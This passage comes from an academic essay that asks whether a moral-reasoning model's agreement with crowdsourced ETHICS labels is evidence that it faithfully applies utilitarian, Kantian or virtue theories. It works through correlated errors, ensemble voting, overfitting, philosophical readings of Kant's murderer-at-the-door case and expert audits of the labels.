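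A component's mistakes further weaken the evidence. If the component gets its theory's verdict wrong with probability e, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With q at 0.8, a component that applies the true theory but errs on 10% of cases agrees with commonsense morality at a rate of 0.74, the same rate as a component that applies the false rival without error. An agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of a theory's truth without a separate measure of how accurately the component applies the theory.

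### When mistakes go together

The figure of 20,000 to 1 depends on treating the 1,000 cases as independent evidence. Beckstead (2013), in a dissertation on the moral importance of the far future, treats moral intuitions as noisy data and uses two compasses to explain why independence matters. One compass has random errors centred on north, so watching it for long enough shows where north is. The other compass's readings vary around a single reading from the first. They give some indication of north, but they share an error that more readings will not remove.

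Suppose that the 1,000 moral cases are ten situations, each retold in 100 versions, and that neither the public's verdict nor the rival theory's changes between versions of a situation. The cases then carry only as much information as ten independent ones, and the ratio drops from about 20,000 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. Real correlations are presumably weaker. But by a rule of thumb from survey statistics, even with a correlation of 0.1 between versions, the 1,000 cases would carry only as much information as roughly 92 independent ones, lowering the ratio to about 2.5 to 1.

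A different kind of correlation, between a false theory's mistakes and the public's, can make agreement evidence for the false theory. Philosophers grow up in the societies whose morality they write about, and they test theories against their own intuitions, so a false theory may well share some of the public's mistakes. Suppose the rival is wrong on 10% of cases, as before, and commonsense morality is wrong on all of those and on another 10%. The rival then agrees with commonsense morality on 90% of cases, while the true theory agrees on only 80%. Agreement favours neither theory when the rival shares half of its mistakes with commonsense morality, and it favours the rival when the share is larger, however reliable commonsense morality is overall.

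The economist Robin Hanson gives an example of an intuition that could have this effect in *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002). The example is the view that slaveholders should protect slaves from freedom, which Hanson says we suspect was a front for self-interest even when its holders were sincere. A theory that allowed for that view would have matched slaveholders' judgments better than a true theory could.

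A model trained on human judgments learns the public's mistakes too. Suppose people are right on 80% of cases, and a model matches their verdicts 95% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Its agreement on a given case is then no evidence that they are right about it, and its verdicts would be right only 77% of the time. Training can correct individual annotators' mistakes, because different annotators make mistakes on different items, but the model keeps the mistakes they share.

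The theory-based components in the MEC model are a less extreme case, but the same kind of crowdworker labelled their training data, so they do not provide independent evidence either. Takeshita and colleagues point out that MEC could also include Delphi, or a similar model for each culture, alongside the theories. That would probably raise the agreement rate on a test like ETHICS, but the increase would mostly reflect what Delphi had learned from people.

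### The gain from combining components

In Experiment 1, the MEC model agreed with more of the commonsense labels than any of its components did. It is tempting to read the difference as three theories correcting one another's moral errors. A simple calculation, which the paper does not contain, gives a duller explanation. Suppose three classifiers match the labels with probabilities p₁ = 0.765, p₂ = 0.715 and p₃ = 0.771, the rates reported for the three components, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least two of them match the label is

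p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.845.

A majority vote would reach about 84.5%, and MEC reached 82.3%. The comparison is loose, since MEC may not have worked by voting on each item. Still, one would expect about this result from three moderately accurate classifiers whose mistakes overlap a little. Takeshita and colleagues themselves expected MEC to beat its components on the commonsense items because it is an ensemble.

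Every probability in that sum is the probability of matching a crowdworker's label, so the gain is in agreement with those labels. The calculation would be the same if all three theories were false, or if none of the components followed its theory.

A majority vote can raise agreement with commonsense labels even if every component applies its theory without error. Suppose three such components each depart from commonsense morality on a different 10 of 100 cases. Each agrees with the commonsense labels on 90 cases, but the majority agrees on all 100 because the other two components outvote the one that departs. The vote removes every counterintuitive verdict, including any on which the lone theory was right and the public was wrong.

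Condorcet's jury theorem gives a respectable argument that voting can lead towards the truth. Under the theorem, a majority is right more often than any single voter if the voters are equally reliable, each is right more often than wrong, and their mistakes are independent. To apply it to moral theories, one would need to know how often each theory is right. The three agreement rates don't measure that, for the reasons already given about q and shared mistakes.

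### Theories with the same verdicts

A likelihood ratio can favour one theory over another only if the two give different verdicts in at least one case. Some philosophers argue that, for any plausible theory, one can construct a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts. Act consequentialism permits an act if and only if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Utilitarians rank outcomes by total well-being, but other consequentialists can rank them differently. To consequentialize a theory, one ranks the outcome of every act it permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. In an example from *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, the view that every agent should treat her own lies as infinitely bad.

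The words "her own" matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows with an example. Abe could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. According to commonsense morality, he should keep his promise. But if broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, and a consequentialist would have to tell Abe to break his. To match the commonsense verdict, consequentialists usually let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. Abe then ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs, on the ground that he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

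Philosophers have used the construction for different purposes. Douglas Portmore wants to keep what people find compelling in consequentialism while avoiding the conclusions they find repugnant in utilitarianism. James Dreier argues that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible world, and that the two are one theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If Dreier is right that the verdicts always match, no agreement rate could distinguish a theory from its counterpart, because both would have the same rate on every test.

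Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that several sorts of moral theory cannot be treated this way. He says consequentialism would have no content if every theory could be. One sort allows dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. If the ranking of outcomes has no loops (where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), some option always has an outcome that no other option beats, so a consequentialist has to permit something. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. Others propose rankings with loops, but Brown disputes that a consequentialist can use them.

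Other critics accept that the verdicts match but reject the explanation for them. The construction can look like a gimmick because any theory could use it. A Kantian, for example, could reproduce utilitarianism by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure. W. D. Ross objected that we think a broken promise bad only because breaking it is wrong, so the consequentialist has the explanation backwards. Portmore answers that reasons to act depend on reasons to prefer certain outcomes. Counting matching verdicts can't settle this dispute, because both sides predict the same count.

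This doesn't protect utilitarianism itself, which has divergent cases because its ranking is fixed. But it complicates the weights in the MEC model, which rest partly on the survey of philosophers. A philosopher who accepts a consequentialized version of ordinary morality could be among the 32% in that survey who support consequentialism, yet agree with the commonsense labels rather than the utilitarian component on nearly every divergent case.

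### Theories that fit too well

Because theorists can choose how a theory ranks outcomes, they can easily fit it to people's judgments one at a time. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Most people think you may keep them, though giving them away would relieve twice as much pain. Schefflerian utilitarianism permits both choices by ranking outcomes both by how well other people fare and by a total in which your own well-being counts ten times as much as anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the figure of ten seems arbitrary. With enough adjustable numbers like this, a theory could match almost any set of judgments, true or false.

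Statisticians call this overfitting. Hanson compares curve-fitting to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting moral principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other. In this comparison, the judgments are data points, the principles are curves, and any judgment may be somewhat wrong. One can always draw a curve through every point, but it will fit the errors too and will tend to predict new points badly. The more error one expects in the judgments, the simpler the principles one should prefer. Hanson adds that this preference for simplicity might lead as far as utilitarianism but need not.

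This effect can be strong. Suppose a simple theory matches 80 of 100 judgments, and a complicated theory matches all 100 by adding an exception for each of the 20 that the simple theory misses. Suppose also that each judgment is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Each of the 20 cases then favours the complicated theory by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1, and together they favour it by 4²⁰, about a trillion to 1.

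But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 exceptions from 100 cases. Suppose we initially find the simple theory exactly as plausible as all those complicated theories combined, and have no reason to prefer one set of exceptions to another. Each complicated theory then starts out about 5 × 10²⁰ times less plausible than the simple one. This outweighs the factor of a trillion in the complicated theory's favor, so the simple theory ends up roughly 500 million times more plausible, even though it contradicts a fifth of the judgments. If the judgments were wrong only 1% of the time, the complicated theory would be overwhelmingly more plausible. The two would be equally plausible at an error rate of about 8%.

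The result depends heavily on whether the exceptions have something in common. Suppose that all 20 involve broken promises, and that giving promises weight of their own was one of 1,000 equally plausible amendments to the simple theory. The penalty for the amendment is then only a factor of 1,000, and the amended theory is favored by about a billion to 1. Defenders of the simple theory can reply with an argument from Beckstead. If some error process affects our judgments in a family of similar cases, those judgments probably go wrong together, so a theory that contradicts many of them is not much worse off than one that contradicts a few. If the 20 promise judgments are either all right or all wrong, the factor of a trillion falls to 4, and the simple theory is again favored, by 250 to 1. So people who agree on every verdict in the data can still disagree about which theory the data support,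 because they disagree about where the errors come from.

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers gives simplicity a smaller role: it should only break ties between moral models that are equal in other relevant respects, because a more complex model may explain more. Powers considers ad hoc additions a greater danger than complexity. Kant's principle that we must treat humanity as an end applies to everyone alike, yet Kant also endorsed the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant arrived at that view, but treats the result as an overfitted model, with a clause added to match what people around him believed. That clause would presumably have raised the theory's rate of agreement with his neighbours' judgments.

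Powers also doubts that the usual scientific safeguards will help much in ethics. Checking whether models agree with one another is of little use, because good moral models agree on easy cases such as promise-breaking and disagree on hard ones such as harming one person to save many. Ethicists also may not have enough good data to set some aside for testing the finished model. Builders of moral models do have enough labelled items, and they routinely test on items that were not used in training. These tests can reveal that a component has memorised quirks of its training items, but they can't reveal a mistake that the annotators share, because the same kind of people labelled the test items.

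## What the theories and ordinary people say about lying

A tester can distinguish a component that follows its theory from one that copies popular opinion only in cases where the two diverge, so the tester has to know what the theory implies in those cases. Lying is a harder test case than it looks. Introductory ethics courses often sum up Kant's famously hard-to-accept view of it in a few sentences, but scholars still dispute whether his theory forbids lying to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Utilitarians have their own difficulties with small lies that nobody discovers.

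### Constant's objection and Kant's reply

The example is much older than Kant. Augustine tells of a bishop who hid a man from the emperor's messengers and told them that he would neither lie nor betray him, even under torture. Augustine then considers a harder case, in which the pursuers ask whether the man is in a particular place and refusing to answer would give him away. He recommends replying that one knows where the man is but will never point it out. The *Introduction* to *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* (Timmermann, 2025) traces the case from Augustine to the eighteenth century, when most writers allowed the lie.

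In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant used the example against an unnamed "German philosopher", who had supposedly called it a crime to lie to a murderer about a friend hiding in one's house. Constant argued that every duty corresponds to somebody's right, so we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied the same year and accepted that he was the philosopher Constant meant, although Timmermann finds no earlier publication in which Kant had defended such an absolute duty to tell the truth.

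Kant's *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* assumes that the householder can't avoid answering yes or no, which rules out both silence and Augustine's reply. Kant first objects to the phrase "a right to the truth". No one's will determines whether a statement is true, so truth is not a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another. But a speaker does control whether he is truthful, meaning that he says only what he believes.

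Kant then concedes that the lie does the murderer no wrong, because the murderer has no right to force an answer, but he holds that it wrongs humanity in general. Contracts, and all the rights that rest on them, require people to be able to rely on declarations, and a liar does what he can to make declarations worthless. Kant's claim, as *Kant and the right to lie* (Wood, 2011) explains, is that a system of rights that depends on truthful declarations can't permit false ones. He is not predicting that one lie will shake anyone's confidence in contracts. In Kant's view, even one exception would destroy the rule's universality, and a man who asks for time to consider possible exceptions before promising to speak truthfully is already a potential liar.

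Kant ends his reply by discussing who is responsible for the consequences. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend is out, and your friend has in fact slipped out without your knowledge. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant says a court could justly hold you responsible for the death, because if you had told the truth as you knew it, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house. But if you tell the truth and your friend dies, Kant says the court cannot fault you. He calls that death an accident because, in his view, you were not free to say anything else.

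It is hard to see why bad luck should count against the liar and not the truth-teller, since either answer could lead the murderer to his victim. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, offers a reason on Kant's behalf. Someone who tells the truth leaves the listener to decide what to do with it, so responsibility passes to the listener. A liar tries to control the listener's decision and so becomes responsible for the results. This explains the difference in responsibility better than Kant does, but Korsgaard still thinks it would be "grotesque" for the householder to say that he had done his part by telling the truth. Kant's argument about contracts also has few admirers. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, calls it "woefully inadequate" and says that Kant adapted it from a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis.

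### Two formulas, two verdicts

Kant's bad argument in a short late essay doesn't settle what his main principle, the Categorical Imperative, implies about lying. Korsgaard tests the lie against two formulations of the principle and gets a different answer from each.

Under the universal-law formula, a person asks whether an action could still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose performed it. A false promise to repay a loan fails this test, and so do most lies, because they work only while people generally trust one another's word. A tall story told as a joke passes, since it can amuse people without deceiving them.

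The lie to the murderer passes too, since it would still work as a universal practice, though for an odd reason. Korsgaard assumes that the murderer hides his purpose, because he hopes to find his victim by asking questions and needs the householder not to know why he is asking. Even if everyone always lied to murderers, he would believe the answer, because he thinks the householder does not know he is a murderer.

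Korsgaard reads the humanity formula, which forbids treating people merely as means, as ruling out any action to which the other person could not possibly assent. Someone who believes a lie cannot assent to it, and neither can someone who sees through it. A lender who knows that a borrower will never repay but hands over the money anyway is making a gift rather than accepting a false promise. The objection applies to every lie, however kind its motive, and Korsgaard thinks it also applies to tidying up an anecdote to get the reaction one wants.

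Korsgaard reconciles the two results by giving the formulas different roles. The humanity formula is an ideal that governs ordinary life, and people may depart from it when following it would make them tools of evil. The universal-law formula sets a limit they may not cross even then. Once the lie to the murderer is permissible, the duty to help others and a duty of self-respect both give the householder reason to tell it, and a person of good character will tell it. Korsgaard presents this two-level theory as a modification of Kant's views, so it is debatable whether a component that followed it would be faithful to Kant.

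Korsgaard's argument depends heavily on the murderer's secrecy. Timmermann points out that in the traditional versions of the story the pursuer arrives openly, with a sword, and he asks why we should be free to lie to a devious murderer but not to an honest one. Korsgaard does discuss a murderer who announces his purpose. She says that the householder should refuse to answer him, and may lie in self-defence if forced to answer. But she bases that permission on a different argument, that people may resist anyone who tries to use their honesty as a tool. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes her first result and argues that the universal-law formula does commit Kant to condemning lies.

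Korsgaard's reading also has a counterintuitive implication. Suppose a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find people who meet his conditions for a gift of money. You know what he is doing and don't meet the conditions, but you could get the money by lying. He has hidden his purpose just as the murderer did, so the universal-law argument gives the same result. Korsgaard accepts that the lie cannot be shown to be impermissible, though she sees no duty that favours telling it and thinks it would be best to tell him that you know what he is doing.

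### Readings that limit the essay to law

Several other scholars argue that Kant's essay is not about personal ethics. Kant divides morality into right, which covers what people can in principle be forced to do, and ethics, which covers what they should do simply because it is the right thing to do. He writes about rights, courts and contracts throughout the essay. Varden (2010) concludes that interpreters were wrong to apply the universal-law test to it.

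Wood takes "declaration" to be a technical term for a statement whose truth others are entitled to rely on, such as testimony under oath or a term in a contract. A falsehood that is not a declaration violates no duty of right. Kant says in his lectures that if an enemy takes him by the throat and demands to know where his money is, he may hide the truth without lying in this sense. A stranger who arrives intending murder can't normally demand a declaration from anyone, so Wood thinks Kant's principles would hardly ever forbid lying to him. He suggests that the better illustration is a witness under oath whose truthful answer will help convict an innocent friend of murder. Wood thinks the witness should tell the truth unless the trial is a sham.

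Kant's wording causes trouble for this solution. He says the murderer "unjustly compels" the householder to speak, yet the lie is still a wrong. Wood acknowledges this and calls it a questionable part of Kant's view. Wood also says the murderer has not extracted the answer by force, while Timmermann says the householder has to answer because the murderer is threatening to kill him too.

Varden's legal reading keeps more of the prohibition. She argues that a lie usually takes nothing from the hearer, who is free not to believe it, so lying to the murderer does not wrong him. The lie is still a wrong "in general", because people could not deal rightfully with one another if they could not rely on what others said. She thinks this general wrong is legally punishable only when someone lies to a public authority or as its representative. The Nazi regime was not a public authority in Kant's sense,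 so people who hid Jews had no duty to tell its officers the truth.

Reading Kant's essay as being only about law need not soften its verdict. Mahon (2012), in *Kant on Lying as a Crime against Humanity*, finds no conflict between the essay's claim that lying to the murderer would be a crime and Kant's legal theory, which permits lies that deprive no one of rights or property. In *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*, Mahon (2011) says that Kant thought lying was never morally permissible and that the neglected question is what he counted as a lie.

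Timmermann adds that an act which violates a duty of right is morally impermissible overall, so treating the case as a legal one doesn't permit the householder to lie. Kant was no more lenient in ethics by then. His *Doctrine of Virtue*, also from 1797, treats any untruthful declaration as a violation of a duty to oneself. His more lenient remarks about lying come mostly from lectures of the 1770s, when he held a different theory of why lying is wrong.

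The textual evidence favours the strict reading of what Kant believed in 1797. It is less decisive about what the Categorical Imperative implies, which is what anyone building a component to follow Kant's theory rather than his opinions needs to know.

### What a utilitarian should say

Act utilitarianism easily permits lying to the murderer, but its verdict on smaller lies can depend on how much weight one gives to effects that are hard to see.

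John Stuart Mill gave great weight to the indirect effects of lying. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he admits that a lie would often get someone out of a momentary embarrassment, but he denies that such lies are useful once we count all their effects. They weaken the liar's own feeling for truthfulness and the trust in what people say, on which social well-being depends. Mill allows exceptions, chiefly when withholding a fact would save someone from great and undeserved harm and the only way to withhold it is to deny it. His examples are keeping information from a criminal and bad news from someone who is dangerously ill.

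Samuel Johnson, whom MacIntyre (1994) quotes, agreed with Mill that one may lie to a murderer, but disagreed that one may lie to a sick man to avoid alarming him. Johnson justified the first lie by a prior obligation not to betray the victim, and rejected the second because "You have no business with consequences". A test that included only the murderer case could not distinguish a component that followed Mill from one that followed Johnson.

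In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick found that ordinary views of truthfulness are less strict than the rule people usually state. Most people would deceive an invalid to spare him a dangerous shock, he wrote, and nobody seems to mind telling fictions to children. He argued that once we accept some benevolent lies, we can decide how far to go only by weighing each lie's benefit against the damage to mutual trust. He also accepted that secrecy can make an act right that would be wrong if done openly, and thought that utilitarians should keep this opinion comparatively quiet.

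According to act utilitarianism, a secret lie can be right even if its benefit is very small. Suppose a colleague asks you whether there is any soup left in the canteen. There is one bowl, but you say it has all gone so that another colleague, who would enjoy it slightly more, can have it. The soup would give the first colleague 10 units of well-being and the second 11, and discovery of the lie would reduce well-being by 50 units through hurt feelings and lost trust. If the probability of discovery is p, the expected gain from lying is 11 − 10 − 50p, so the lie is right if p is below 2% and wrong if it is above. With no chance of discovery, lying produces one more unit of well-being than telling the truth, provided that it doesn't also make you a little more willing to lie next time.

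W. D. Ross made the classic objection to verdicts of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, with all other consequences equal. Ross thought we plainly have no duty to break the promise for one extra unit, and that only a much greater difference in value would justify breaking it. He applied the same thinking to lies because he believed that people who enter a conversation usually promise, implicitly, to tell the truth. The soup lie breaks that implicit promise for one unit of good. The lie to the murderer also breaks it, but saves a life, so Ross could allow it.

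A utilitarian may reply that other consequences are never equal in real life, and that we are used to lies and broken promises having bad effects that the example excludes. This may explain why the verdict feels wrong, but if the case is as Ross describes it, act utilitarianism still implies that we should take the extra unit.

Wood raises a related difficulty for Sidgwick. A witness who swore to tell the truth unless a lie would lead to a more just outcome would have no credibility with a jury. An act utilitarian can count that loss of credibility as a reason not to announce the exception, but not as a reason to avoid a lie that nobody will ever detect.

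### What people judge

Psychologists have found that people approve of many lies that benefit the person deceived. In *Are Liars Ethical?* (2014), Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer reported three studies that used money games to set honesty against kindness. In the first, participants judged people who told a lie that helped their partner to be more moral than people who told a truth that served themselves. The second used chance to separate the effects of the lie, the intention behind it and the result. In the third, participants' judgments varied with what the lie did to the person deceived but not with what it did to the liar. Act utilitarianism counts both people's well-being equally, so the participants were not simply adding up gains and losses.

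Levine's *Community Standards of Deception* (2022) looks beyond games to everyday communication. It concludes that people regard deception as ethical, and want others to deceive them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. Harm is unnecessary, roughly, when the truth would hurt someone without helping them learn or do anything useful. Levine identifies eight unwritten standards that describe when this happens. On this account, it matters whether someone can still act on an honest opinion. For example, criticism of a speech is more useful the day before it than a minute before.

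These results concern lies that help the person who hears them, so they provide little evidence about the lie to the murderer, which hinders the hearer's plans and protects somebody else. Participants in the 2014 studies also judged the liar's character. People can think well of someone for telling a kind lie and still believe she should have told the truth, so a favourable judgment of her is not equivalent to labelling the lie "not wrong".

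At least one company holds its AI models to a stricter standard than these participants applied to people. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that they should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people they interact with. It says this includes white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike, although it acknowledges that many people think these are fine. Claude may still decline to give an opinion, or choose kindly what to emphasise. A model that followed this rule perfectly would lose a point on the gift case in any test scored against ordinary opinion. It would also give the strict Kantian verdict, although its developer did not ask it to apply Kant's theory.

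### Four lies compared

The table lists four lies. In the second, you say that you love a gift you dislike. The third is the secret lie about the soup, with no risk of discovery and no lasting effect on your habits. In the fourth, you borrow money by promising to repay it when you don't intend to. The lenient reading is Korsgaard's. Levine's research is relevant to the gift lie, but the other entries for ordinary opinion are estimates, not survey results.

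| Lie | Act utilitarianism | Strict Kantian reading | Lenient Kantian reading | Ordinary opinion | Divergent case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the murderer | Right | Wrong | Permissible (disputed) | Right (estimate) | Yes: the strict reading departs from opinion |
| About a gift | Usually right (disputed) | Wrong (disputed) | Wrong (disputed) | Acceptable if the truth would only hurt | Yes: both Kantian readings depart from opinion |
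| For a slight secret gain | Right, if there really are no further costs | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (estimate) | Yes: act utilitarianism departs from opinion |
| To obtain a loan | Wrong in ordinary circumstances | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (estimate) | No |

The gift case is surprisingly difficult for every theory. Mill's argument about habits and trust could reverse the utilitarian verdict if the lie saves the giver only a moment's disappointment. For a Kantian, the verdict depends on the purpose of the remark. If you want the giver to believe that you like the present, your purpose would be defeated if everyone did the same, because nobody would believe such praise. If you only want to be polite, the remark may work as a ritual phrase that nobody takes literally, like Korsgaard's joke. Kant asked whether a polite formula such as "your obedient servant" counts as a lie, and noted that it deceives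 no one. On Wood's account of declarations, the remark would break no duty of right either.

If we take the entries at face value, a component that followed act utilitarianism without error would match ordinary opinion on three of the four lies. So would one that followed the lenient Kantian reading, though the two would contradict each other on the gift and the soup. A component that followed the strict reading would match opinion on only two, the lowest score of the three, even if it were the only one built to follow Kant as he wrote in 1797.

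A component that followed Ross could match ordinary opinion on all four, because Ross lets important duties outweigh the duty not to lie but doesn't let one extra unit of good outweigh it. So a component could have both a high agreement rate and a high score on the Ross-style duty items in ETHICS without having learned any Kantian principle.

Disputes about what a theory implies also weaken the evidence from divergent cases. Suppose a tester is certain of the strict reading. With the 5% error rate used earlier, an answer of "wrong" about the murderer gives the tester 19-to-1 evidence that the component is faithful to the theory, and "permissible" gives equally strong evidence that it copies ordinary opinion.

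Now suppose the tester thinks the strict and lenient readings are equally likely to be what Kant's theory implies. A faithful component then answers "wrong" with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, while the copy still does so with probability 0.05. The answer "wrong" favours fidelity by 10 to 1, which is still good evidence. But the answer "permissible" favours the copy by only 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9 to 1. A component that allows the lie may be applying Korsgaard's reading or copying the public's view, and this case gives the tester only weak evidence about which.

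The tester could instead choose one reading in advance and grade the component against that reading alone. Each answer would again count fully as evidence, but only about whether the component follows the chosen reading, either strict Kantianism or Korsgaard's theory. Lying to the philanthropist is then a useful extra case, because Korsgaard's universal-law argument permits it, while strict Kantians would forbid it and most people would presumably condemn it. A component that allowed the lie to the murderer because it had learned popular opinion would be unlikely to allow the lie to the philanthropist.

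The soup lie tests a utilitarian component only if the description rules out discovery and any effect on the speaker's habits. Otherwise, a component that answers "wrong" may have estimated the chance of discovery at more than 2%. Items of one or two sentences, like those in the commonsense part of ETHICS, have little room for such details.

### Verdicts computed by a program

Another way to determine what a theory implies is to write it as explicit rules and have a computer derive the verdicts. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) does this for lies using answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts, rules and exceptions, and a solver finds every consistent outcome.

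Their main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which seems to be built on Kant's reply to Constant. In their slightly simplified version, soldiers interrogate Pablo about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. When the soldiers press him again, he says that Ramon is in the cemetery, intending to deceive them. By bad luck, Ramon has moved there, and the soldiers kill him.

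The program keeps Pablo's beliefs separate from the facts and works out the consequences of each possible answer under both. It assigns a value of −4 to a killing and −3 to a lesser harm, such as punishment for a lie the soldiers discover. Under the deontological theory, it is impermissible to be dishonest or to enable a killing. Two theories that Icard and colleagues call "principialist" are based on Constant's position and allow exceptions to honesty. One excuses lies to people with murderous intent, and the other excuses lies when honesty would lead to a worse result. One consequentialist theory judges an action by the consequences Pablo expects, and the other judges it by what actually happens.

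Both lies are impermissible under the deontological theory and permissible under both principialist ones. Judged by actual consequences, the Madrid lie is permissible and the cemetery lie is not. The expected-consequences theory permits both lies when Icard and colleagues assess each statement on its own, but only the Madrid lie when the program compares complete decisions, including silence and attempts to escape. By the program's rules, Pablo should expect −4 from telling the truth and −3 from naming the cemetery, because the soldiers will punish him when they find nobody there. He expects no harm from naming Madrid, which is far enough away for him to escape while they search. Even with every number fixed, the consequentialist verdict on the cemetery lie therefore depends on whether the statement is assessed alone or compared with his other options.

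The two principialist theories give different verdicts if the question comes from a friend with a private motive for killing Ramon instead of from the soldiers. The program then no longer classes the questioner as a murderer, so the theory based on who deserves the truth forbids the lie. The theory that compares results still permits it.

The deontological verdicts show that explicit rules can depart from the theory they are meant to represent. In the assessment of single statements, where silence and escape are unavailable, the deontological theory forbids Pablo's truthful answers as well as his lies, because telling the truth would enable a killing. In his essay, however, Kant makes truthfulness a duty and treats the resulting death as an accident. Icard and colleagues deliberately added the rule against enabling a killing to show the tension between duties, and they don't claim to have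 formalised each theory completely. But someone who graded a Kantian component against these verdicts would mark it down for returning Kant's own verdict that one should answer truthfully.

An explicit program has an advantage over a neural component because anyone can find the rule responsible for a verdict and argue about whether it belongs there. Someone testing a trained language model usually has only its answers. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design*, looked for contradictions among such answers, a test that doesn't require prior agreement on the theory's correct verdict. They gave three fairly small open models three versions of each scenario under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, including scenarios in which truthfulness conflicts with good consequences. They translated the responses into logical statements with help from another AI system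 and human annotators, then compared them in pairs.

The rate of contradiction ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of these contradictions may be less serious than they look, because the versions differed slightly in the moral tension they described as well as in style. But where the facts are the same, this check works even in the murderer case, because a deontological component that forbids the lie in one wording and permits it in another is not reliably following either the strict or the lenient reading.

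## Expert checks of whether a model follows its theory

A component can be perfectly consistent and still apply the wrong theory. Someone who knows the theories has to examine its verdicts to find out which one it applies. Takeshita and colleagues had three doctoral students in philosophy do this in their second experiment.

### Three philosophers and 20 pairs

The team ran the MEC model and Delphi on 20 pairs of short items from the commonsense part of ETHICS. They asked the students whether each component's output properly reflected its theory, and whether the final outputs of MEC and Delphi matched the students' own moral judgments.

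| Output | Standard | Pairs on which the output met it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian component | Utilitarianism | 12 of 12 |
| Deontological component | Deontology | 13 of 15 |
| Virtue-ethical component | Virtue ethics | 17 of 17 |
| MEC | The students' own judgments | 14 of 16 |
| Delphi | The students' own judgments | 13 of 16 |

The totals differ because the students could not judge some pairs without more context. For the components, Takeshita and colleagues counted only pairs that all three students had judged. They do not explain how they combined the three opinions on a pair into one score. They also give 16 as the largest number of pairs used, which is inconsistent with the 17 for virtue ethics.

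They took the results to suggest that the components give appropriate verdicts for their theories. Samples this small can rule out random guessing, which would get 12 out of 12 only once in 4,096 attempts, but not fairly frequent mistakes. A utilitarian component that matched its theory on only 78% of such pairs would still get all 12 right about one time in 20. For 13 out of 15, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. MEC and Delphi differ by only one pair, which is no basis for preferring either.

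More pairs from the commonsense set would not help much, because the theories seldom depart from popular opinion there. Suppose that a theory and commonsense morality disagreed on 10% of the pairs, and that neither a faithful component nor a copy of commonsense morality made random mistakes. The copy would get all 12 pairs right with probability 0.9¹², or 28%, so a perfect score would favour the faithful component over the copy by only about 3.5 to 1. If they disagreed on 2% of the pairs, which seems more likely after the filtering that ETHICS went through, the ratio would be below 1.3 to 1.

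The missing pairs make this worse. Eight of the 20 pairs for utilitarianism are missing, perhaps because its verdict depends on consequences that a single sentence rarely reports. Pairs with obvious verdicts stay in the count, while those about which a utilitarian would want to know more drop out, even though the theory's verdicts on them are the most likely to surprise us.

The students also judged verdicts that the components had already given. Finding a utilitarian reason to condemn someone who feeds expired meat to a neighbour's dog is easy, and finding one based on character is about as easy. The students' approval would have been stronger evidence if they had written down what each theory implied before seeing the outputs.

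The three students were not impressed with Delphi or MEC as advisers. Two preferred Delphi's single answer to a single question over MEC's ranking of options. The third preferred the ranking because people tend to dismiss a bare answer that they did not expect. One student thought MEC would help a user with no training in ethics more than Delphi would, because it draws on several positions. The other two thought neither system would help such a user, and all three thought neither would help an expert. Their main complaint was that moral deliberation depends on reasons and neither system gives any.

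Takeshita and colleagues had expected users to treat the three component verdicts as a kind of explanation, but accepted that the students' answers refuted this. They propose giving each component a template, so that the utilitarian one would output that action A is more choiceworthy than action B because A has higher utility. They add that it would be better to explain why A has higher utility. Without that explanation, the template would not help an expert check whether the component follows its theory, because the the output would be the same whether the score came from an estimate of well-being or from the unpleasant words in the description.

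### An audit of the labels

Experts can also check a benchmark's labels instead of a model's outputs. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both professionally trained as academic philosophers, checked the labels in the data that Takeshita and colleagues had used to train their components. They relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue parts.

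The experts disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the utilitarian pairs. They found that 17% of the utilitarian prompts and 8% of the deontological ones lacked the context needed to answer them correctly. A model could answer another 18% of the deontological prompts without ethical reasoning, by ruling out what is physically impossible. Suppose someone who was asked to feed the cat replies that the cat has flown to Mars. A model can reject that excuse without any concept of duty.

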